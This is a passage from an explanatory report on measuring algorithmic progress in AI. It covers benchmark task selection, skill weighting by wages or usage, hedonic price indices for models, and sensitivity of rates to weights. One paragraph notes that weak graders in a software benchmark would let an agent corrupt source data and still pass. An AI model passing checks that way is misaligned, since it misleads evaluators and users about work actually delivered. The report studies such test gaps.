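| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Weighting by price more than halves most of the scores, because the agents succeeded on cheaper projects. It also puts GPT-5 ahead of Grok 4. These differences are based on very few cases, since each agent completed four to six projects.

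Scores have risen a lot since then. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports completion rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The rise is due partly to better models and partly to changes in how the agents are run. They now have up to 24 hours per project, more professional software, and a second agent that criticises the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out.

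Mazeika and colleagues also propose a price index called autoflation, the percentage fall in the cost of all 240 projects if each goes to the cheapest method, human or AI, that can complete it. The bundle is fixed, so this is a Laspeyres index. It also avoids infinite multipliers, because a project that no AI could complete already had a freelancer's price, and the first AI to complete it therefore brings a finite saving.

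However, the formula leaves out failed attempts and the cost of checking. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable up to $150 per project. At that limit, 240 attempts would cost $36,000, a quarter of what the freelancers charged, but Fable completed only about 38 of the projects. The actual cost was presumably lower, because the limit was meant to let most attempts finish.

### What graders can check

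The choice of tasks matters even among tests of paid work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents, which consists of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In February 2026 the top scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on both APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index.

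Brand and Burnham attribute much of the difference to how the tasks were selected. The Remote Labor Index includes only work that judges can assess by looking or listening in a web viewer, so it leans heavily towards design, video and audio. GDPval is mostly research and writing. APEX-Agents mixes the relevant documents with unrelated ones, whereas the other two provide only what the task needs. None of them involves talking to a client or colleague. The prices and wages are real but apply only to kinds of work that someone has found a way to grade.

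Snorkel AI's more recent *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers more industries with fewer tasks. It has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, about two for each. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, a difference of one task, but Astra's average score is higher than Opus's when partly completed tasks earn some credit.

An economic weight can also cover work that a test doesn't check. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, distinguish what a task must deliver to the next person from what the score checks. In one task from the software benchmark APEX-SWE, an agent must upload a table of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the agent's script runs and writes a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file's contents with the original table. Hua and colleagues found that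 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type had a similar gap, so an agent could alter the source data and still pass. If we weighted such a task by the full price of the job, the index would count value that the agent may not have delivered.

### The mix of benchmarks and the mix of jobs

Most benchmarks have no economic weights, and the mix of work they cover together is very different from the mix in the labour market. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to O*NET's occupations and activities. Human annotators agreed with about 90% of the matches.

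The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, a field that Wang and colleagues put at 7.6% of US employment. Three other highly digital fields get very little attention.

| Field | Digital share of work | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

They blame convenience, since benchmark designers favour work that is easy to specify and to check automatically.

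Wang and colleagues also calculate weights for skills, which is closer to what an index of algorithmic progress needs. O*NET rates how important each activity is in each occupation. The weight of a skill is then

Σ employment × importance

summed over occupations, or Σ salary × employment × importance if the weights should reflect earnings. By employment, "getting information" has a weight of 3.1% and "working with computers" 2.4%. The benchmarks focus heavily on these two and largely neglect interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs. The weights are only approximate, because an importance rating doesn't say how many hours anyone spends on an activity.

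The mismatch could matter a lot. If coding had a weight of 7.6% and everything else gained 2× in year 1, the geometric index would be 2.3, compared with 4.5 if coding and everything else had equal weight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the benchmark designers' defence that better software engineering can speed up work in many other fields. Hulten's weights partly support this defence because they are based on total sales, including sales to other industries, so software would count for more than its share of employment suggests.

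All these sources provide weights or baskets, but none provides compute multipliers. Researchers would have to measure those separately for each kind of work, such as legal work or management. An economist would find a multiplier for legal work at least as useful as another one for mathematics.

### Weights from use

Records of what people do with AI are an alternative to data on human jobs. Anthropic's Economic Index, first published in 2025, sorts conversations with Claude into O*NET tasks. In the first report, about 37% of conversations concerned computing and mathematics. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many developers, publishes counts of the tokens those models process.

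Weighting skills by their share of conversations can give very different results from weighting them by their share of tokens. Suppose people have 1,000 conversations that each ask a factual question and use 500 tokens, and one coding conversation that uses a million. Coding accounts for 0.1% of the conversations but two thirds of the tokens. The token share better reflects where compute goes, which is what Hulten's rule calls for, but neither share is a good guide to how much the answers are worth.

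The main objection to usage weights is that people use AI for what it already does well. According to OpenRouter's study of its traffic, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late that year, as coding agents improved. In year 1 of the running example, a weight of 0.11 on coding gives an index of 2.4, and a weight of 0.5 gives 4.5. The estimated gain nearly doubles because people used AI more for coding after it improved. A skill that AI barely has gets almost no weight because almost no one uses it, so the index would miss a breakthrough there until people found out about it. Patwardhan and colleagues similarly call usage a lagging indicator, because new technologies can take decades to spread through an economy.

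A company that wants to know how much cheaper its present AI workload has become should weight skills by their share of that workload. Averaging the old and new weights, as the Törnqvist index does, removes some of the bias of using either set alone, but it still gives no weight to a skill that had no users at either date. Forecasters interested in such skills would do better with weights from human work, since employers already pay people for many things that AI can't yet do.

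Usage also differs between services. Claude is popular with programmers, and OpenRouter's customers are largely developers, so neither dataset represents everyone who uses AI.

### Wages and the value of the work

Weights based on human work also have problems. GDPval's dollar values measure the cost of a professional's time, which can differ greatly from the value of the result. A lawyer may spend ten minutes spotting a clause that would have ruined a merger and two days formatting documents. Weighting by wages makes the formatting count almost a hundred times as much as spotting the clause.

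The time a task takes people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. In the Remote Labor Index, models' success rates don't fall as projects take people longer. The Center for AI Safety notes that models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Weighting long tasks heavily could therefore reward progress that was easy to make.

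Wages still measure what an employer saves when AI does work the employer would otherwise have paid for, which is the right measure for a firm cutting costs. This measure is too high for work that nobody would have paid a human to do, and too low for work worth far more than it costs. It also leaves out the harm that mistakes can do. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing GDPval entries as catastrophic, for reasons such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, and Patwardhan and colleagues say that their cost estimates exclude such damage.

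The Remote Labor Index comes closer to valuing output, because its prices are for whole projects. But competition between freelancers keeps those prices near the cost of their time, and the price of a kind of work will fall further once AI can do it. An index weighted by current prices would give each skill less weight as automation made it cheaper. This is reasonable for measuring further savings, but an index that started from the new prices would barely register the savings already made. Fixing the weights before prices fall avoids this problem.

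Neither wages nor usage helps the regulator, because the hazardous skill has no legitimate market and its weight should depend on how much harm it could do. If an attack takes several steps and an attacker needs help with all of them, the step that AI does worst is the bottleneck, so the regulator should track the smallest gain across the steps rather than an average.

### Equal weights

Some researchers weight all skills equally. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides human cognitive ability into ten domains and gives each 10% of a total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Equal weights are easy to understand and don't change with the market.

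Equal weights are still a choice, though, because the result depends on the boundaries between domains, as it did in *Paloma*. Three of the ten domains concern memory: working memory, storing new memories and retrieving old ones. Mathematics is one domain, and programming has none of its own. If we merged the three memory domains into one and weighted the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to about 65%.

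The score is also an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories, an ability no human worker could manage without. Fares Fourati proposed a replacement the same year in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. It averages the results of many means, from the arithmetic mean to ones that penalise weak domains more heavily, and it lowers GPT-5's score to 24%. The original score treats the domains as perfect substitutes, while Fourati treats them as complements to some degree. Neither paper derives the degree of substitution from data. A geometric mean would have scored GPT-5 at zero, which seems too harsh for a model that millions of people found useful.

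### Output per unit of compute and the share of tasks

An AI laboratory automating its research faces the problem of complements directly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, suggests that the laboratory should track efficiency and capability separately instead of using a single number. Efficiency is the research output per unit of inference compute on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

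In the model, tasks are complements with σ = 0.61, and the supply of AI labour is the amount of compute times its efficiency, measured in equivalents of human researchers. We can use Tadepalli's formula to calculate how much research a laboratory would do, compared with what its human staff would do alone.

| AI labour compared with human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
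|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 10 times | 4.3× | 11× |
| 100 times | 5.5× | 68× |
| Unlimited | 5.9× | 367× |

If AI can do only half the tasks, efficiency gains can raise output at most sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI labour only equals human labour, extending it from 50% to 90% of tasks adds nothing to output, because the same labour is spread over more tasks. A single index of progress would not show which of these two limits applies.

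Tadepalli asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. In the model, this happens only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Each has a "return", which is in effect the number of times it doubles for every doubling of research effort, and both returns must exceed 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of such an acceleration. The firmer result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of simulations.

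The capability estimate needs weights for research tasks. Tadepalli weights each task by the hours a person would need to do it, and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. On the tasks METR uses, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The Remote Labor Index results contradict Tadepalli's assumption for freelance projects in general, but the Center for AI Safety accepts it for coding, and AI research has more in common with coding than with jewellery design. A direct measure would be better, and Anthropic has moved towards one. According to Tadepalli, it divided its model research into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it, but published only the totals.

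The efficiency estimate also depends on weights. Tadepalli pools four yearly rates: 3.2× from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on science questions, 2.7× from pretraining loss, 2.5× from image recognition, and 1.1× from the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that doesn't depend on scale. None of them measures progress at AI research. Uncertainty about the pooled rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration occurs, more than all the other inputs together.

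At Tadepalli's central estimate for the growth of research staff, the efficiency condition requires a gain of about 2.4× a year. If the two-skill example described a real year of AI progress, the software firm's index of 8.5 would be well above this threshold and the recall-heavy index of 2.3 would fall slightly below it.

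## Reading weights from prices: hedonic regression

A software firm and a quiz publisher put different weights on coding and recall, but they buy AI models in the same market, and prices there contain some information about which skills buyers pay extra for. However, coding has no separate price, because developers sell access to a whole model, usually at a price per million tokens that covers all its skills.

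Economists had the same problem with computers, which bundle processor speed, memory and storage. They solved it with hedonic regression, which estimates a price for each characteristic by comparing products that have different amounts of it. In principle, it could also supply the weights for an index of AI skills.

### How the regression works

The method starts with the prices and test results of many models over many months, and fits an equation such as

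log price = a + β_c × coding + β_r × recall + δ_t + error

The logarithm is natural. The coefficients β_c and β_r are the market's prices for coding and recall. Each is the rise in log price associated with one more unit of that skill when the other stays the same. The month effect δ_t is shared by all models on sale in month t, so changes in it show how the price of a model with fixed skills moves over time. If δ_t falls by 0.5 in a year, the same skills cost e^(−0.5), or about 61%, of what they did a year earlier.

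Suppose we measure each skill by the logarithm of effective compute, and the regression gives coefficients of 0.4 for coding and 0.1 for recall. Doubling a model's effective compute in coding is associated with a 32% higher price, and doubling it in recall with a 7% higher price. Dividing each coefficient by their sum gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the index for year 1 of the running example is 10^0.8 × 2^0.2, or 7.2.

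The month effects also capture gains from new products that a matched-model index can miss. A matched-model index follows only products on sale in both periods compared. If a developer launches a much better model at the price of its old one, and keeps the old price unchanged, the index doesn't move, even though buyers now get more for their money. In the regression, the new model is cheap for its skills, which lowers the month effect. The choice of method matters in practice because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in the consumer price index, as Zhu (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence*.

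### Separate prices for correlated skills

To price coding and recall separately, the regression needs models that are on sale at the same time and have different mixes of the two skills. The mix may vary little between models. In the earlier eight-model example, coding and recall scores had a correlation of 0.96. Old-method models scored the same on both tests, and new-method models scored 14 points higher in coding than in recall, so the regression can estimate the relative price of the two skills only from that 14-point gap.

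Suppose all eight models are on sale, and each extra point on either test raises the log price by 0.02. Now suppose the developers price the four new-method models 20% lower as a launch promotion, or 20% higher for some other reason unrelated to the skills. These are exactly the models with more coding than recall, so the regression attributes the whole difference to the skills.

| Price of new-method models | Weight on coding | Weight on recall | Index for year 1 |
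|---|---|---|---|
| In line with their scores | 50% | 50% | 4.5 |
| 20% lower | 10% | 90% | 2.4 |
| 20% higher | 83% | 17% | 7.6 |

The two coefficients add up to 0.04 in every row, so the estimated price of being better at both skills is stable. Only the split between the coefficients is unstable, but an index needs that split when the skills improve by different amounts.

The problem would be worse if the old models left the market when the new ones arrived. The 14-point gap would then appear in the same month as the new models, and the regression couldn't separate the price of coding from the month effect at all.

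With more data, random errors in prices tend to cancel, but correlated scores slow this down. At a correlation of 0.96, the standard error of each coefficient is about 3.6 times what it would be with uncorrelated scores. Real benchmarks can be less correlated than that. Among the ten that Zhu uses to link older and newer tests, the median rank correlation between pairs is 0.81. If every pair had an ordinary correlation of 0.81 and all ten went into one regression, the standard errors would be about 2.2 times as large as with uncorrelated scores. None of Zhu's benchmarks covers every model, so a regression with ten separate scores would also have to drop models with missing scores or guess those scores.

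### The OECD's quality score

The usual way round this is to combine the benchmarks into one quality score before looking at prices. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) did so for the OECD in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, and their quality-adjusted price index fell by 80% on average in two years.

The method note for the underlying database, the OECD's *AIKoD data*, divides the quality of a language model into four kinds of task: school-level tasks, graduate-level tasks, novel tasks and qualitative performance. One benchmark measures each kind, and the quality score is a weighted sum of the four results. The note doesn't give the weights or derive them from prices, so the index covers several skills but doesn't weight them by how much buyers value each one.

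In an update, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that language model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. The earlier paper reported a similar figure, but it covered March 2023 to January 2025 and included image and sound models. The OECD says prices fell sharply for all uses, including coding and agents, but a price index for each use is not the same as a price for each skill.

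Later studies of AI prices don't estimate separate skill prices either. Zhu combines 64 benchmarks into a single scale, and a team led by Hans Gundlach uses one benchmark at a time. Economists studying computers, by contrast, could put directly observable characteristics such as clock speed and memory into the regression.

### An index of token prices

Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, many of them from archived web pages, and 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. The two datasets have 500 models in common. The prices are for text and code, and are calculated at a ratio of three input tokens to one output token.

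The capability scale comes from an item-response model, which the ECI also uses. Zhu first fitted ten "anchor" benchmarks that had enough results from both older and newer AI models, then held them fixed while placing the other 54 on the same scale. Zhu compared four price indices.

| Index | Method | Period | Yearly fall in log price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jevons | Geometric mean of monthly price changes for continuing listings | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 0.07 |
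| Matched-model chain | Follows each listing's own price over its life | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 0.07 |
| Pooled hedonic | One regression for all months | Feb 2024 – Jul 2026 | 0.26 (−0.14 to 0.62) |
| Rolling hedonic | A new regression for each 13-month window, with the latest monthly changes chained | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. Zhu chose the rolling version in advance as the main version, partly because it lets the price of capability change over time. In that version, log prices at constant quality fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40%, compared with 7% a year for matched models.

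We can split the 0.51 into two parts using

change in month effect = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, which, by the regression's estimates, would have raised log price by 0.58 a year. Quality-adjusted log price therefore fell by 0.51 a year. The whole decline came from better models arriving at similar prices, and matched-model methods miss most of it.

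Half of the index's total rise came in February and September 2025, when cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.28. So the annual rate mostly describes 2025 and is a poor basis for a forecast.

An earlier version of the paper reported a faster fall of 0.73 a year for a period ending in August 2026. In that month Zhu switched from archived pages to live ones, which changed the listings in the data. The 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median price change of zero, so the November version ends in July.

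### Same ranking, different rate

Each model's capability is an estimate, and Zhu handled the errors in three ways. The simplest treats the best estimate as exact. The second, regression calibration, pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered the market in the same month. The third, plausible values, was the method chosen in advance. It repeats the calculation with 20 random draws from the range of capabilities consistent with each model's scores. Because the draws are made without using prices, they weaken the measured link between price and capability, and Zhu regards the resulting 0.51 as conservative.

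Zhu then tested the anchors and found that on six of them, models from different years scored differently even when their estimated capability was the same. The six are MMLU, GPQA Diamond, the school mathematics test GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and a set of school science questions. Leaked test questions in the training data could produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

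Removing the six and refitting the scale hardly changed the order of the models (the rank correlation between the old and new scales was 0.998), but it changed the price index much more.

| Treatment of error | Yearly fall, all ten anchors | Yearly fall, without the six | Price of capability, all ten | Price of capability, without the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
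| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Best estimate treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

The price of capability is the median coefficient, in log price per standard deviation. Under the last two treatments, removing the six benchmarks lowers the yearly rate by 0.40 and 0.51. Under plausible values, the drop is 0.17, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.67, so it could be zero.

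An invented example with three models shows how this can happen. In month 1, model X costs $1 and model Y costs $4. In month 2, a better model, Z, costs $4. Two capability scales rank the models in the same order but space them differently.

| | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of X | 0 | 0 |
| Capability of Y | 1 | 2 |
| Capability of Z | 2 | 3 |
| Price ratio for one extra point | 4 | 2 |
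| What Z would have cost in month 1 | $16 | $8 |
| Fall in price at constant quality | 75% | 50% |

The prices and the ranking are the same on both scales, and Z is one point better than Y on each. But X and Y are further apart on the second scale, so the fourfold difference in their prices is spread over two points instead of one. This makes each point worth less, including the point by which Z improves on Y.

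Zhu's results follow this pattern. With best estimates treated as exact, the average gain in capability was 1.48 standard deviations with all ten anchors and 1.55 without the six. But removing the six halved the coefficient that puts a price on the gain and reversed its trend. With all ten anchors, the price of capability fell from 1.24 in the first 13-month window to 0.63 in the last, while without the six it rose from 0.27 to 0.49.

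Doubling every capability score halves the coefficient and leaves the index unchanged, but stretching one part of the scale more than another can distort the index, and a rank correlation can't detect that. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI, but the two could still give different price indexes. Estimates of algorithmic progress from latent scores, such as the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found, have the same weakness because they divide one distance on the scale by another.

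The test doesn't prove that the six benchmarks are contaminated or that the lower rates are correct. The six come from Zhu's own audit, and most of the anchors are so old that almost no model in the data predates them, which rules out a before-and-after comparison. In all six cells of the table, the hedonic index still falls at least 4.7 times as fast as the matched-model chain. But two of the six intervals include zero, so the evidence supports the direction of the gap better than its size.

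### Usage weights and the price of a finished task

All four of Zhu's indices weight every model equally, regardless of how much it is used. Zhu also had 2025 OpenRouter usage data for 56 models. A pooled hedonic price index for these models fell about 7-fold a year (1.94 in logs) with equal weights and about 22-fold a year (3.07 in logs) with models weighted by their share of tokens.

The weights here apply to models instead of skills, but changing them still tripled the yearly factor. The intervals, 1.05 to 2.80 and 1.70 to 4.06, overlap considerably. Even with equal weights, the fall was much faster in this group than in the full dataset, so we can't use the group to correct the main estimate.

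Full purchase records would allow a better answer. *Quality Adjustment at Scale* compares hedonic methods with methods that estimate buyers' valuations from the price and quantity of each product. But public data on AI don't include spending on each model over the whole period.

A price per token can also mislead if newer models use more tokens for the same job. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, and found no reliable trend. One version of this index rose by 0.31 a year, another rose by 0.79 and a third fell by 0.48. Every interval included zero, and the result is compatible with a large fall or a large rise. The token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months, so the index couldn't capture changes in a model's token use over time.

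The OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI may be rising even as token prices fall, because agents use many more tokens per task.

### The cheapest model at a fixed score

Another way to hold quality constant is to choose a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Like a compute multiplier for one skill, this method depends only on which models reach the score, so it needs no capability scale and the spacing of scores doesn't matter.

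In 2025 Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks. The price per token for a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price per token for matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines were recent, and Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is the price per token times the number of tokens the model used. They then fitted

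log cost = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × time

where the logit is a transformation that stretches scores near 0% and 100%. This is a hedonic regression with one characteristic, so it does depend on the spacing of scores. They ran it separately for science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering. In the main version they left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

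The cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower than those of Cottier's team because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data began a year later, in April 2024, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The estimate for software engineering is much less certain than the others because it is based on only 19 models.

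*The plunging price of thought*, a 2026 report by Emberson and Roodman, searches across models, reasoning settings and token budgets for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance. According to Zhu, it finds that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu has per-task costs for only 14 of the 87 models on the report's cost frontier, so these costs can't be used to confirm or contradict that rate.

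| Source | What stays fixed | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | The model | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | Capability on one scale | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| OECD, language models | A weighted quality score | Jan 2024 – Apr 2026 | About 2-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on one benchmark | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
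| Emberson and Roodman | Level of performance | Since 2023 | About 13-fold |
| Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI | Score on one benchmark | Apr 2023 – Mar 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |

Part of the spread comes from following the cheapest models instead of the whole market. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two. But this can't be the full explanation, because even the lowest prices fell slowly in Zhu's data. They fell 1.6-fold a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold among those above the 75th percentile. Counting tokens doesn't explain the rest either, since the extra tokens in Gundlach's costs should make the fall slower. The different periods probably matter, because Zhu's window starts after the early years in which Cottier's team saw large falls.

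The measured rate also depends on the benchmark and score chosen. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest range of scores and a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest. They also cite earlier work by Erol and colleagues, in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. So the fixed-score method avoids the spacing problem but produces many different rates, and anyone who wants one number has to average them.

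*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models by market tier instead. Token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models (1.6-fold). However, a tier isn't a fixed level of capability, since today's economy model may outperform an expensive one from two years ago.

### Prices, value and cost

Even a precise estimate of the price of coding wouldn't measure what coding is worth to a given user. The economist Sherwin Rosen showed in 1974 that buyers and sellers together determine hedonic prices, so these prices depend on costs and competition as well as on what buyers want. If ten firms sell good coding models and only one sells a model with reliable recall, recall may have the higher price even if most buyers care more about coding. An index weighted by these prices would therefore reflect scarcity as well as usefulness.

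The month effects have a firmer interpretation. As Zhu notes, Ariel Pakes showed in 2003 that a hedonic index is an upper bound on the change in the cost of living. If last year's capabilities cost 40% less, a buyer can stay as well off for 40% less, and may save more by switching to a different model. So the true saving is at least as large as the fall in the index, provided the prices are the ones buyers actually pay.

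AI prices are often an unreliable guide to technical progress. Zhu's data contain list prices, which leave out discounts for large customers, for work that can wait and for text the system has already processed. If these discounts grew, the prices customers paid fell faster than the index. A developer may also sell below cost to win customers, or charge a large margin while it has no close rival. A price cut can therefore reflect a change in strategy rather than in technology.

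Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove some of these effects by using open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Any company can run such a model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of the computing. They divided the fall in cost for these models by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remainder, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms, which they define to include better training data. They had too few open-weight models to make this estimate for software engineering.

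That figure happens to match the loss-based estimate of roughly 3× a year from Ho and colleagues, but Gundlach's figure is for the computing needed to use a model, while algorithmic progress as defined at the start is about the computing needed to train one. These two quantities can move in opposite directions. If a developer halves the number of parameters and trains on four times as much text to get the same performance, training compute doubles by the rule C = 6 × N × D, while the computing needed to generate each token falls by about half. The price of using the model could then halve without any improvement in training methods.

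## How far the headline rate moves when the weights change

Weights can come from wages, token counts, market prices or statistical fits, and no single set suits every user. Recalculating the index with other weights shows how much the choice matters.

### Sweeping the weights

An average with fixed weights can't be lower than its smallest input or higher than its largest. In year 1 of the running example, every such index therefore lies between 2 and 10. If w is the weight on coding, the geometric index is

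10^w × 2^(1−w) = 2 × 5^w

| Weight on coding | Harmonic | Geometric | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 6.7 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a government promises to review its AI policy if algorithmic progress exceeds 4× in a year. The geometric index passes 4 at a coding weight of 0.43, the arithmetic index at 0.25 and the harmonic index at about 0.63. These thresholds are more useful than the full range of 2 to 10, because people can argue about whether coding deserves a weight of 0.43. The weight would be only 0.076 if it were based on the share of US jobs in computing and mathematics, but at least 0.43 if it were based on programming's share of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025.

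Other conclusions reverse at other weights. The geometric index for year 2 is 10 × 5^(−w), so progress appears to slow down if coding has more than half the weight and to speed up if it has less. With a coding weight of 0.6, the index would pass the government's threshold in year 1, at 5.3, and miss it in year 2, at 3.8.

The standard manual for such tests is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008. It advises varying the weights along with the other choices behind an index, such as which components to include, how to scale them and how to average them. For the weights, this comes down to four steps:

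1. Decide which weights an informed person could defend.
2. Sweep through them if there are two or three components, or draw many random sets if there are more, and recalculate the index each time.
3. Record the spread of results and the weights at which a conclusion flips.
4. Drop one component at a time and recalculate.

Published tests often follow this outline but are easy to pass. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which cites the OECD's advice, scores industries on their exposure to AI. Its author drew 10,000 sets of weights, each within five percentage points of the original, and found that five industries moved by an average of only 0.19 places in the ranking. In year 1 of the running example, raising the coding weight from 45% to 55% moves the geometric index only from 4.1 to 4.8. The indexes for the software firm and the chatbot user were much further apart, at 8.5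 and 2.3.

Drawing weights at random from a wide range can also make an index look less sensitive to weights than it is. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) used 500 draws from a Dirichlet distribution, the usual way to generate random weights that add up to 1. If every split between coding and recall is equally likely, the middle 90% of draws put the year-1 index between 2.2 and 9.2. If each skill is instead divided into five sub-skills with the same multipliers, and every combination of the ten weights is equally likely, the range shrinks to between 3.0 and 6.7. It shrinks because random draws seldom put nearly all the weight on the coding sub-skills, although real users often do.

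The biggest limitation of these tests is that most examine rankings rather than rates of progress. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which ranks AI benchmarks by how useful they still are, varied one internal weight from 0.6 to 0.9 and got rank correlations above 0.999. A rate of progress needs its own test because it can change even when the ranking doesn't. In year 1, the new method beats the old one under every set of weights, but the size of the gain varies fivefold. In Zhu's price index, too, a change that barely altered the ranking of models altered the rate a good deal.

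With real data, the bounds are also uncertain, because the largest multiplier in a long list is often the worst measured. The figure of nearly 30,000 in MIRI's post is an example. Dropping such outliers before quoting a range is safer.

### Four measures of acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests whether a conclusion about AI progress holds across four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2.

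For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. To test the best curve, it dropped single observations, or in the daily series blocks of a tenth of the data, and kept any other curve that came out best in at least 5% of these trials. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by including only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from three large developers. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

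On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line as its best fit. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on working under the benchmark's limits, which are five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. But the WeirdML data covers only about a year before the reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change of pace.

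Epoch AI warns against generalising from the other three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted both subjects. Computers can check the answers, which makes both well suited to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from automatic marks on its own attempts. Progress may not have sped up as much in skills that are harder to check.

Three against one isn't really a vote, either. The ECI already contains many mathematics and coding tests, and WeirdML is one of its benchmarks.

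The weights mainly affect the size of the acceleration. If one skill improves at a steady rate and another accelerates, any fixed mixture of the two also accelerates. Suppose all skills improved at the same pace until the easily checked ones sped up 2.5-fold, while the others carried on as before. The index would show a 2.2-fold speed-up if the easily checked skills had a weight of 0.8, and a 1.3-fold speed-up if they had a weight of 0.2. It would show no speed-up only if it left those skills out or included others that had slowed down.

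Epoch AI's stability test dropped models rather than benchmarks, so it doesn't show the effect of changing the weights inside the ECI. Even a single model can have a large effect. In a later analysis with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. The non-reasoning line begins with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the next record came almost a year later. Refitting that line to the published scores without GPT-4 raises its slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, which cuts the speed-up of reasoning over non-reasoning models from 2.2-fold to 1.3-fold.

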